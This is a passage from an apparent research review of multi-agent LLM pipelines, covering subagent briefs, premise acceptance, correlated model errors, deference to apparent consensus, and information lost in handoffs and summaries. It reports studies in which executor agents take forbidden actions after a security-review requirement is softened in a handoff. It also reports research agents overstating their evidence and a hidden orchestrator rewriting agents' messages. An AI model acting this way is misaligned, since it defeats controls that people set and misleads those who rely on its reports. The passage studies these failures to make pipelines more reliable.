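Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the briefs, mostly without success. They had three small models list what each subagent needed and then write the brief, but this didn't raise any model's pass rate. Worked examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 points in scenarios with two roles, but made little or no difference with five roles and didn't help the other two models pass any scenarios. GPT-5.5 did better with medium reasoning (63.3%) than with low or high reasoning (53.3% each), but this was tested on only 30 scenarios.

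All these figures describe only the briefs. Nobody ran the subagents, so nobody knows how many of the errors would have changed an answer. Scoring the written briefs also depends on matching phrases, which can penalise a good paraphrase.

### Handing over too little, too early or not at all

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company by running 11 agents in six departments, each with access only to its own systems. The agents pass work directly to each other, so any of them may have to write a brief. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

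Yu and colleagues found that delegation kept failing in three ways, which they illustrate with cases but don't count. Sometimes an agent never handed the work over, even when the task told it to. Sometimes it left out something essential. One agent asked a colleague to write an article for the company's knowledge base but didn't include the text. When the colleague asked for it, the first agent ended its work without replying. Sometimes an agent delegated too early. One asked the testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that didn't exist yet, then created the branch but never repeated the request.

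The false premise in the request about the branch was obvious at once because the edit failed. If a brief attributes a fall in sign-ups to the new pricing, the subagent can complete its task without noticing a problem, even if that explanation is wrong.

The case of the missing article text shows the risk of relying on subagents to object. The subagent did what a careful one should do, but the task still failed because the other agent wasn't prepared to answer.

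### Choosing what goes into a brief

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state the exact question, the sources and tools the subagent may use, the format of the report, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This advice is sensible, but the handbook includes no test of it. An orchestrator could follow all of it and still pass on a false premise, for example by asking for the release year of a film that doesn't exist. Four other choices are more relevant to framing.

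The best-supported practice is to copy the user's request into every brief word for word, though the support is indirect. Srivastava and colleagues show that paraphrase loses details and that agents that read the original specification don't have this problem, but neither they nor the other studies compare the same briefs with and without the user's words. For *The Calamity Club*, a copy would have shown the subagent four other titles and no mention of a film, which might have led it to take the novel in its search results seriously.

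Having ordinary code paste the user's request into each brief is safer than asking the orchestrator to do it, because extra instructions achieved little in these studies. Srivastava and colleagues plan to send a file with the specification straight to the subagent, which is a similar approach, but they haven't reported results. Claude Code also offers a "fork", which according to Anthropic's documentation is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork therefore gets the user's exact words, but also every suspicion in the orchestrator's earlier messages.

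Copying the user's request has limits. Each brief still has to specify which part of the request belongs to that subagent, or five subagents may each try to answer all of it. Some requests contain material that one of the roles shouldn't see, such as the private tests. The user's own wording may also be slanted, as in "Why did sign-ups fall".

Marking the orchestrator's guesses as guesses would deal with the *Sebring* problem. The brief could say that the title is probably a novel by Kristen Ashley but that the user didn't specify this. The subagent could then use the guess to search, and would know which words it may discard if the guess is wrong. None of these studies tests such labels. Single agents can recover from their own bad guesses, which suggests that labels could help. But the subagent in the *Calamity Club* case ignored three search results and might have ignored a label too.

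A label is probably better than a prohibition. Sun and colleagues warn against telling a subagent "do not do x" when it would never have thought of x, and compare this to telling somebody not to think about elephants. "Do not assume that pricing is to blame" would introduce the idea of pricing to a subagent that was only going to count payments. They don't measure this effect either.

Stating the question before any suspected cause takes no extra work, but there is no direct evidence that it helps, because none of these studies varies the order. It may be most useful for catching questions that already assume a cause. For example, "Which part of the new pricing drove customers away?" assumes that the pricing was responsible, so an orchestrator that has to write the question first, without a cause, has to ask a different one.

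The last choice is to let the subagent reject the premise. In the closest experiment, the instruction to report blocked pages helped GPT-5 a little and seemed to hurt gpt-oss. Reporting a blocked page is easier than telling the orchestrator that its question is wrong, so permission alone may not help much. Giving the objection a fixed place in the report should help, so that the orchestrator doesn't treat it as a minor detail. The pipeline also needs a rule for responding to the objection, such as writing a new brief or asking the user. Otherwise, the objection may go unanswered, as the request for the missing article did.

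### The sign-ups brief, rewritten

In the sign-ups case, the orchestrator gave one subagent the payment records and told it to find which part of the new pricing drove customers away. A brief that follows the four choices might read:

> The user asked, "Why did sign-ups fall in March?" Your part is the payment records. Did the number of new paying customers change between February and March? If so, what else changed? We know that the counter on the website shows fewer sign-ups in March than in February. Our guess, not the user's, is that the company changed its prices at the start of March and that this may have put people off. Start your report with the monthly counts, then give any explanation you think likely. If the records suggest that sign-ups did not fall, or that the question is wrong in some other way, say so in a separate section headed "Problems with the question". List any records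 you could not open.

The new brief requires the subagent to count new customers in both months, whereas the old one had it look for cancellations. The subagent finds 600 new customers in each month. The new brief also has a place to report the awkward result, so the subagent doesn't have to explain it in terms of prices.

Writing "the counter may be broken" in the brief would rely on hindsight, since the orchestrator has no reason to suspect that yet. The brief only states that the number came from a counter on the website, which gives a subagent that finds steady payments something specific to doubt. An orchestrator can identify the source of any premise in the same way, by asking how anybody knows it.

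The guess is the most debatable part of the brief. The subagent can count payments without any theory about prices, so the orchestrator could leave the guess out here. The guess would be more useful to the subagent that reads support messages, which has thousands of complaints to search and needs a place to start.

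## Keeping subagents independent of the brief and of each other

Even a careful orchestrator will sometimes write a bad brief. If five subagents get it, they can compensate for each other's mistakes but not for a flaw in the brief they all received.

Some pipelines share briefs by design. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how models delegate, include a command that starts many subagents from one prompt template. Only the item each subagent works on changes, so any fault in the template reaches all of them.

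### Five subagents, one brief

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orchestrator misframes one brief in ten. A subagent chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time under a good brief and 20% under a bad one. A single subagent is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

Suppose five subagents now share a brief, and the pipeline takes the majority answer. At least three of the five are right 94.2% of the time under a good brief and 5.8% of the time under a bad one. Overall, the majority is right 85.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058). Adding subagents moves the 94.2% towards 100% and the 5.8% towards zero, so the total can approach but not exceed 90%.

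If each of the five subagents gets a separately written brief, and the briefs go wrong independently, the subagents are like five independent voters who are each right 74% of the time. Their majority is right 88.6% of the time, and adding more subagents raises that further.

| Subagents | One shared brief | Separate briefs with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
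| 11 | 89% | 96% |
| Very many | 90% | Nearly 100% |

With five subagents the gap is only three points, but unanimous answers differ much more in reliability. They are wrong about 10% of the time with a shared brief and 0.5% with separate briefs. The share of bad briefs is also 10%, so a unanimous answer does almost nothing to rule out a bad brief.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a rough formula for how many independent votes a group is worth: *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example above, ρ is about 0.17, so five subagents with a shared brief are worth about three independent votes, and even a very large number are worth only about six.

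### How readily models accept a premise

The calculation assumes that a bad brief misleads most of the subagents that read it. Tests using leading questions suggest this assumption is realistic for many models, but not all.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured factual accuracy on questions that took a claim for granted, at five levels of strength. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, were less accurate at the strongest level than at the weakest, and reasoning made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. gpt-oss-20b fell from 73% to 16% with reasoning switched off and from 79% to 30% with medium reasoning. Qwen3 8B fell from 75% to 37% without reasoning and from 80% to 55% with it.

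Those models only answered questions, whereas a subagent can search for evidence that its brief is wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether searching corrects an initial error. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each made of short documents that equally supported a right and a wrong answer, and gave agents a keyword search tool and eight tool calls. In some runs the user also named the wrong answer as a tentative belief and asked the agent to check it.

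| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Searches turned up less evidence for the right answer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Searches turned up less evidence for the right answer |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | The agent opened that evidence less often |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | The agent opened the evidence and still got it wrong |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | The agent opened the evidence and still got it wrong |
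| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | The agent opened the evidence and still got it wrong |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

Some of the loss in the first two rows may come from the search tool, since a query with the wrong name retrieves documents that also contain it. But the user in this experiment admitted doubt and asked for a check. An orchestrator that writes "find which part of the new pricing drove customers away" does neither, so a real brief could do more damage.

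Fault diagnosis has the same problem. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) analyzed 48,000 simulated diagnoses and found that agents rarely dropped a theory they had picked up from a hint in the prompt, even when later tool results contradicted it (cited in Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, 2026).

Telling agents to be more sceptical has had uneven results. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5 gained 30 points and Qwen3-Next gained 23, but MiniMax lost 10.5, even though it opened more of the opposing evidence. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that making models better at rejecting false premises consistently made them worse at answering questions with true ones, because they also rejected premises they merely couldn't verify. Most briefs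 are presumably sound, so a pipeline that tells every subagent to doubt its brief could lose more accuracy than it gains.

### How apparent agreement changes an answer

Subagents can also lose their independence by seeing what other agents concluded. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) studied this in *Not Just RLHF*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used 400 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered correctly and confidently on its own. They then showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, ending with a statement that all three agreed.

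A model's input labels each message as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool, and this label affected how often the arguments changed the model's answers. The arguments flipped 76% of the answers when they came in a user's message, and 98% when they came as the model's own earlier messages or as tool output. Even deliberately weak arguments flipped nearly every answer when they came as tool output.

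The appearance of agreement mattered more than the arguments did. Three unattributed arguments in a user's message flipped 36% of answers, no more than a single insistent user did. Adding a statement that all three agreed raised this to 81%. In a test with four other models, three wrong models and one right one flipped only 13% of answers when their responses appeared in a user's message, while four wrong models flipped 80%. When the responses appeared as the model's own earlier messages, three wrong out of four flipped 60%.

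A single dissenter protected strongly against flips. When one of the three models argued for the right answer instead, the flip rate fell to 5% in a user's message, 25% in the model's own messages and 44% in tool output. Most of this benefit remained when the dissenter stated the right answer without giving reasons.

Models seem to show this kind of deference even before RLHF, the training on people's ratings of their answers that researchers often blame for it. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared tuned models with their untuned base models in four model families, and the base models flipped at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. Tuning sometimes reduced the deference, and in one condition it cut Qwen's flip rate from 92% to 38%.

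In the main experiments, a flip means that the model's internal activations were closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one when the prompt forced it to pick a letter immediately. The percentages therefore don't count written answers. With four wrong voices, removing the forced choice lowered the flip rate from 80% to 68%. The models tested were small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a large model that reasons before answering may resist better.

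Even so, keeping other agents' conclusions out of a brief takes little effort. A line such as "three analysts agree that pricing is the cause" gives the subagent a count of opinions but no evidence it can check. A warning in the prompt is weaker protection. The best one Kumarappan and Mujoo tried cut flips from 76% to 11% against the attack it was written for, but only from 64% to 50% against a bare assertion of the wrong answer.

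Whether subagents know that an orchestrator exists might also matter. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared three kinds of five-agent group in 365 preregistered runs using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and some had a hidden orchestrator that edited messages and passed them on as policy updates.

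Fukui's main measure is a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private notes and the number of protective words in the agents' output, and falls with the number of sexual words. Under a long set of ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader. This shows that the set-up changed what the agents wrote and where, but not that anything like dissociation happened inside the models. The difference also can't be attributed to visibility alone, because the hidden orchestrator rewrote messages while the visible leader sent out signed summaries.

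The experiment also can't show whether hiding the orchestrator harms the work. In a code review with three planted errors, every group found at least one, so the result couldn't reveal a difference between groups. The keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 reviews of a document with no planted errors. Some of the data was collected before Fukui registered the study, although the analysis was done afterwards. None of the runs tested a slanted brief.

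### Separate briefs from one model

A pipeline could make its briefs more independent by having the orchestrator divide the question several times, each time in a fresh context without the earlier divisions. But the same model may make the same mistake each time. In one of the briefs that Stojanovska and colleagues describe, GPT-5 mistook a novel's title for a song's, and it might well have done so again in a second brief.

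Broader evidence suggests that models repeat themselves and each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found heavy overlap, even when the request was reworded. For a typical request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison, and prompting made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

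Partial independence still helps. Suppose half the misframings in the earlier example come from something that affects every brief, such as the user's wording or a tendency of the model, and the other half arise separately in each brief. Five separately briefed subagents are then right about 87% of the time, halfway between the two earlier results, and the ceiling on accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

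Varying the prompt has helped in some experiments but not in others. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving voters different strategies for competition problems, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the prompting strategy had a negligible effect on whether programs failed together. But in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), twelve different prompts for checking a proof did better than the best single prompt run twelve times.

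Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, come closest to varying the framing itself. They had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes/no question, had one model answer all three, and took the majority answer. This generally did better than a vote among three models that answered the same interpretation. The gain may not carry over to stronger models, because GPT-4 did better on two of the three datasets when it answered the original question.

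Varying the prompt may help when it changes what the agent looks for, which would reconcile these results. The proof-checking prompts covered different aspects of a proof, and many of the yes/no questions were ambiguous. The competition problems each had one clear meaning, so the prompts changed only the method. If so, five paraphrases of "which part of the new pricing drove customers away" would add little, while a brief that starts from the payment records and another that starts from recent code changes could add a lot. Four studies on quite different tasks are weak evidence for this, though.

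Subagents with different briefs can also converge because they use the same search engine. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. Rewording the subagents' briefs doesn't avoid this, but giving them different sources does.

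### Different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using a different model for each subagent may not produce independent opinions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but tempting answers are the kind that can defeat a vote. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

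Newer studies find the same pattern on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

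An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Voting, like any other method that picks one of the models' answers, fails when every model is wrong, so its accuracy here cannot exceed 94.8%, just as a shared bad brief limited accuracy to 90% in the invented example.

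Whether two models come from the same developer is a poor guide to how similar their errors will be. On one set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen, which come from different developers. A builder can learn more by running the candidate models on past questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

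Mixing models still helps somewhat. Chen found that a group of different models did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. In the study of generated code, programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model. However, voting gained less than half of what it would have if the failures had been independent, and no group did better than the best single model.

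All of these studies gave every model the same question, so they don't measure what happens when the question is slanted. A different model may be better at resisting a bad premise, as the Claude results in Xiao and Yu's experiment suggest, but it still receives that premise. If a pipeline can use a second model in only one place, having it write some of the briefs may make the subagents more independent than having it answer them.

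### Rival hypotheses and withheld theories

An orchestrator can also deliberately give subagents different briefs. In the sign-ups case, it could ask one to investigate pricing, another to look for a fault in the measurement and a third to look for a change in website traffic. Subagents tend to pursue the theory in their brief, but this does less harm when the theories differ.

The orchestrator can't treat the results as votes, since it told each subagent what to look for. It has to compare the evidence, so each brief should ask for the strongest evidence for and against the theory. The list also has to include the true cause, but the orchestrator overlooked the counter the first time and may do so again, so one subagent should look for explanations that aren't on the list.

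Seegers and colleagues tested a similar design on faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person who reports a fault sometimes suggests a cause. The pipeline removes the suggested cause from the report, leaving a neutral description of the symptoms, and gives it to a single analyst, which has to look for evidence for and against it. Up to four other analysts work independently from the neutral description without seeing the suggested cause. They use different methods of diagnosis, and every hypothesis they submit has to address the evidence against it.

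In tests on 12 past incidents, the pipeline's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the pipeline and $0.94 for the single agent. The two extra cases could be chance, and the pipeline differed from the single agent in many ways besides how it handled the reporter's theory.

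In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter blamed the speed-limit control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory and missed the fault. In the pipeline, an analyst that hadn't seen the theory noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which had switched off the search for undrivable ground. The neutral description included the excess speed but not the reporter's explanation for it. If it had left out both, the analyst would have had no clue to follow.

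Withholding the theory from every analyst would also have been a mistake. In another incident, only the analyst that received the reporter's theory produced the explanation that both human experts gave the top rating.

The ramp case also shows how a pipeline can lose the benefit of using independent analysts. The pipeline ranked hypotheses higher when several analysts had reached them, so the correct one, which only one analyst had found, came third. The analysts also shared a single timeline drawn from the truck's recording, so an omission in that timeline would have affected all of them.

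A pipeline can also have an agent challenge the framing directly. In *FALCA* (2026), a "falsifier" agent receives the main agent's proposed answer and looks for evidence against it. It is also instructed to report wrong assumptions and searches that were too narrow. Because the falsifier starts from the proposed answer, it checks that answer rather than providing another independent opinion.

### One subagent with only the user's words

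An option that takes fewer resources is to give one extra subagent only the user's request. It can't inherit the orchestrator's suspicions because it never receives them. The nearest tested case is the Volvo analysts who worked without the reporter's theory, but they received a rewritten description rather than the original words.

The extra subagent is more useful for detecting a bad brief than for voting on the answer. In the invented example, suppose that five subagents share the orchestrator's brief and a sixth sees only the user's request. The request is sound, so the sixth is right 80% of the time. In a vote, the other five would usually defeat it when the brief is bad, which is when it is most needed. But it disagrees with the majority in 77% of the jobs with a bad brief and only 23% of those with a good one, so a disagreement raises the chance that the brief is bad from 10% to 27%.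 That isn't enough to overturn the majority, but it is a good reason to reread the brief.

The alarm only detects assumptions that the orchestrator added. The sixth subagent still shares any assumption in the user's question, such as that sign-ups really fell. It may find the broken counter anyway, since its brief doesn't point it towards pricing, but it would be more likely to if it also had the payment records.

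## Reporting findings and handing work on

A subagent's report leaves out most of what the subagent read, and the orchestrator, which hasn't seen the originals, can rarely tell what is missing. Even a fact that stays in the report can seem less important than it is. In the sign-ups case, the subagent could present the steady payment counts as a reason to doubt the sign-up counter or as a minor caveat to an explanation based on pricing. Only the first version is likely to make the orchestrator check the counter.

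### When a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether information is still available in a handoff ("semantic availability") and whether it still constrains what the next agent does ("operational preservation").

In one task, an agent has to send a summary outside the company before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. A reviewing agent that can see the policy notices this. A second agent then writes the handoff and calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The agent that acts on the handoff acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

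In all 1,296 episodes of this kind in the main experiment, the reviewer had correctly found the blocking condition. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy. Sun, Wang and colleagues varied how the second agent produced the handoff. They counted the condition as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out something the executor needed. The table shows the main types.

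| Type of handoff | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferred (a later agent is supposed to settle the approval) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Condition folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
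| Compression that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression weakened the condition most often, but deferring ownership led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. The executor's actions depend on what the handoff still contains and on the executor's own instructions, so the amount of damage to the condition doesn't determine whether it takes a forbidden action.

The difference is probably because compression mostly deletes information, while deferring ownership can add a reason to go ahead. After repeated compression, 86% of the handoffs had lost the instruction to stop, but nearly half still had the safe alternative, such as requesting approval. An executor can take that alternative without knowing why it is needed. In one case of deferred ownership, the handoff made an old memory note look like authorization and left the executor with a vague duty to check.

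Another comparison in the study fits this explanation. An ordinary two-step summary weakened the condition every time and led to forbidden actions in 54% of runs. The rate rose to 83% with a three-step summary that also presented delivery as already agreed. However, the number of steps also changed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The comparison between compression and deferred ownership is also confounded, because the deferral episodes had a single handoff, while in the compression episodes one model call simulated the whole chain.

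These rates aren't estimates for ordinary pipelines, because Sun, Wang and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the condition and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. Those instructions to the executor create part of the link between weaker wording and forbidden action. The rates also varied widely between models. Across all types of handoff, DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning weakened the condition in 70% of episodes and took a forbidden action in 43%, while GPT-5.4-mini weakened it in 23% and never took a forbidden action.

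Calling a compulsory review a formality is also closer to a factual error than to a framing, since anyone with the policy could see that it was wrong. But the fact that approval was missing remained visible and accurate throughout, and reclassifying the review determined what happened next. A report on sign-ups can go wrong in the same way, though no policy forbids the orchestrator from blaming the new prices, so it has no rule to fall back on unless the subagent states what its finding rules out.

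### Repairing the report or the reader

Sun, Wang and colleagues divide a blocking condition into four parts: the instruction to stop, the unmet requirement, whoever can resolve it, and a safe alternative. To test repairs, they took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and had executors act on each with and without the missing parts.

Without repair, executors recognised the blocking condition in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised it in 99.2% of runs and took no forbidden actions. The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe one, which may explain some of the improvement.

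A related test used freshly written handoffs and restored one part at a time.

| Part restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet requirement | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| Safe alternative | 10.9% |
| Instruction to stop | 0% |

Restoring the unmet requirement hardly helped, because an executor can read that a review is incomplete and still proceed. Similarly, in the sign-ups example, an orchestrator can repeat the line saying that payments held steady and still blame the prices. An explicit instruction, such as "Do not give a cause for the fall until somebody has checked the counter", is much harder to ignore.

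The other approach left the damaged handoffs alone and changed the executor's instructions. A mild prompt to check for visible authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter one cut them to zero. The condition was still weakened in 95.3% of the handoffs.

This matters if anyone else uses the handoff. A second executor without the authorization prompt would be at risk again, and a tester who looked only at final actions would conclude that the handoffs were sound. A sceptical orchestrator might recognise a bad report on sign-ups, but if it saves that report to memory, a later agent may accept it without question.

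### Facts that outlast their restrictions

The same kind of loss occurs with private information. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 scenarios in which an agent summarizes a conversation for another agent. The conversations contain facts the next agent needs, along with restrictions and qualifications such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". A judge model scored how well each survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (preserved).

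| Model | Restrictions, ordinary summaries | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The length limit matters. With a limit of 40 words instead of 25, GPT-5-mini scored 0.92 on restrictions. Under the 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the restrictions disappeared entirely, depending on the model, while none of the facts did. Agents also rarely replace a missing restriction. In a review of 40 handoffs written without a privacy cue, only three limited how the next agent could use the sensitive fact.

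The wording of the restriction strongly affected whether the next agent disclosed the fact. With no restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 44 of 48 outputs. "Use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6 and an explicit statement that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2. These counts cover exact phrases and known aliases. A judge that also caught paraphrases found more disclosures but the same steep drop from "use discretion" to the more explicit wordings. This suggests that "treat the sign-up figures with care" is a poor substitute in a report for "nobody has checked the counter".

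Wang and colleagues also tested a separate field listing who was allowed to see each fact. When they filled it in from the correct answers, disclosures fell to zero out of 48 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. When they reversed the entries, disclosures rose to 44 and 38, and even with 5% of the entries wrong, there were two or three. Such a field can preserve what an agent reports about its finding, but it can't correct the report if the agent has misunderstood the finding.

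Disclosure and framing are different problems, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but both involve a similar selection of what to keep. A summarizer will probably keep "The website recorded 2,000 sign-ups in March" and is more likely to drop "Nobody has checked the counter," which limits how the orchestrator should use that figure.

### Summaries of summaries

A pipeline may summarize the same finding several times. A subagent condenses what it has read into a report, the orchestrator condenses several reports when its context fills up, and another agent may write the final answer from that shorter version.

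In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured what such chains lose. The agents played 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, and each attempt scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space for all the game's rules.

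All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt, and for the other two, about as well as the single agent had on its third attempt or earlier.

To find out why, Liu changed what the writer of each note could read and what the next agent received. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten games where the chain had lost most.

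| What the next agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |

The single agent with a full memory scored 4.24, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the last one. In the games with the largest losses, giving the writer the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost.

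Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has already worked out. Some observations only become meaningful next to later ones, and by then they are no longer in the note. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes support this. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next one did too 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

The payment counts in the sign-ups case are this kind of observation, because they look unremarkable until somebody compares them with the counter.

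When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, about the same as with an ordinary note. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score to 3.83, perhaps because a longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain.

The games are artificial, and their chains of eight are longer than the single step from a subagent to its orchestrator. The result matters more for long jobs, where an orchestrator keeps a running summary and updates it after every batch of reports. It is safer to store the original reports and raw figures outside the context and write each new summary from those. If that isn't possible, a longer summary is the next best option.

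### What disappears first

Earlier experiments passed a text through a series of models, as in the game of telephone. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer translation chains distorted information more. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that messages drifted faster when the agents had no instruction to pass them on accurately.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked which details of a 195-word news story survived 100 steps through Gemini 3 Flash, which was asked for "the important parts" at each step. Across 100 runs, an average of 34% of the story's 26 marked details reached the end. The city's name always did, but percentages, quotations and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps, short enough to matter in a pipeline with only two or three handoffs.

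In tests with texts that contained four competing arguments, the arguments that people tend to find more persuasive kept 25% of their content on average, and the weaker ones kept 14%. For example, an environmental argument for building apartments kept 34% of its content when it was the only argument in the text, but 14% when it appeared with three others. A steady payment count may be at a similar disadvantage when the other four reports are all about pricing.

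A reader may not notice the loss. In follow-up experiments, people rated the texts from the end of the chains as more credible than the originals, although they remembered fewer of the facts.

Summaries can also make a finding sound more certain or more general than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten older models, released up to early 2025, and found that their summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations. If anything, asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made these generalizations more common.

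Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that most of the five models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. The effect can build up. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, adding instructions to preserve meaning and certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

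Certainty can also fall as text is passed along. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, hedged texts became more assertive and very assertive ones became less so, until all of them sounded moderately confident. An orchestrator that judges confidence by tone may therefore be unable to tell a well-supported finding from a guess.

Summaries may be especially likely to drop informal hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges and kept formal hedges more often.

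Research agents still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of agents' reports with the documents they cited. On one set of questions, a judge model rated 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol as materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62% of the conclusions it flagged.

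The agents may overstate conclusions partly because they don't read much of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The rest of their evidence came from search results, which can leave out a study's limitations. When the agents received the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change alone reduced the share nearly as much.

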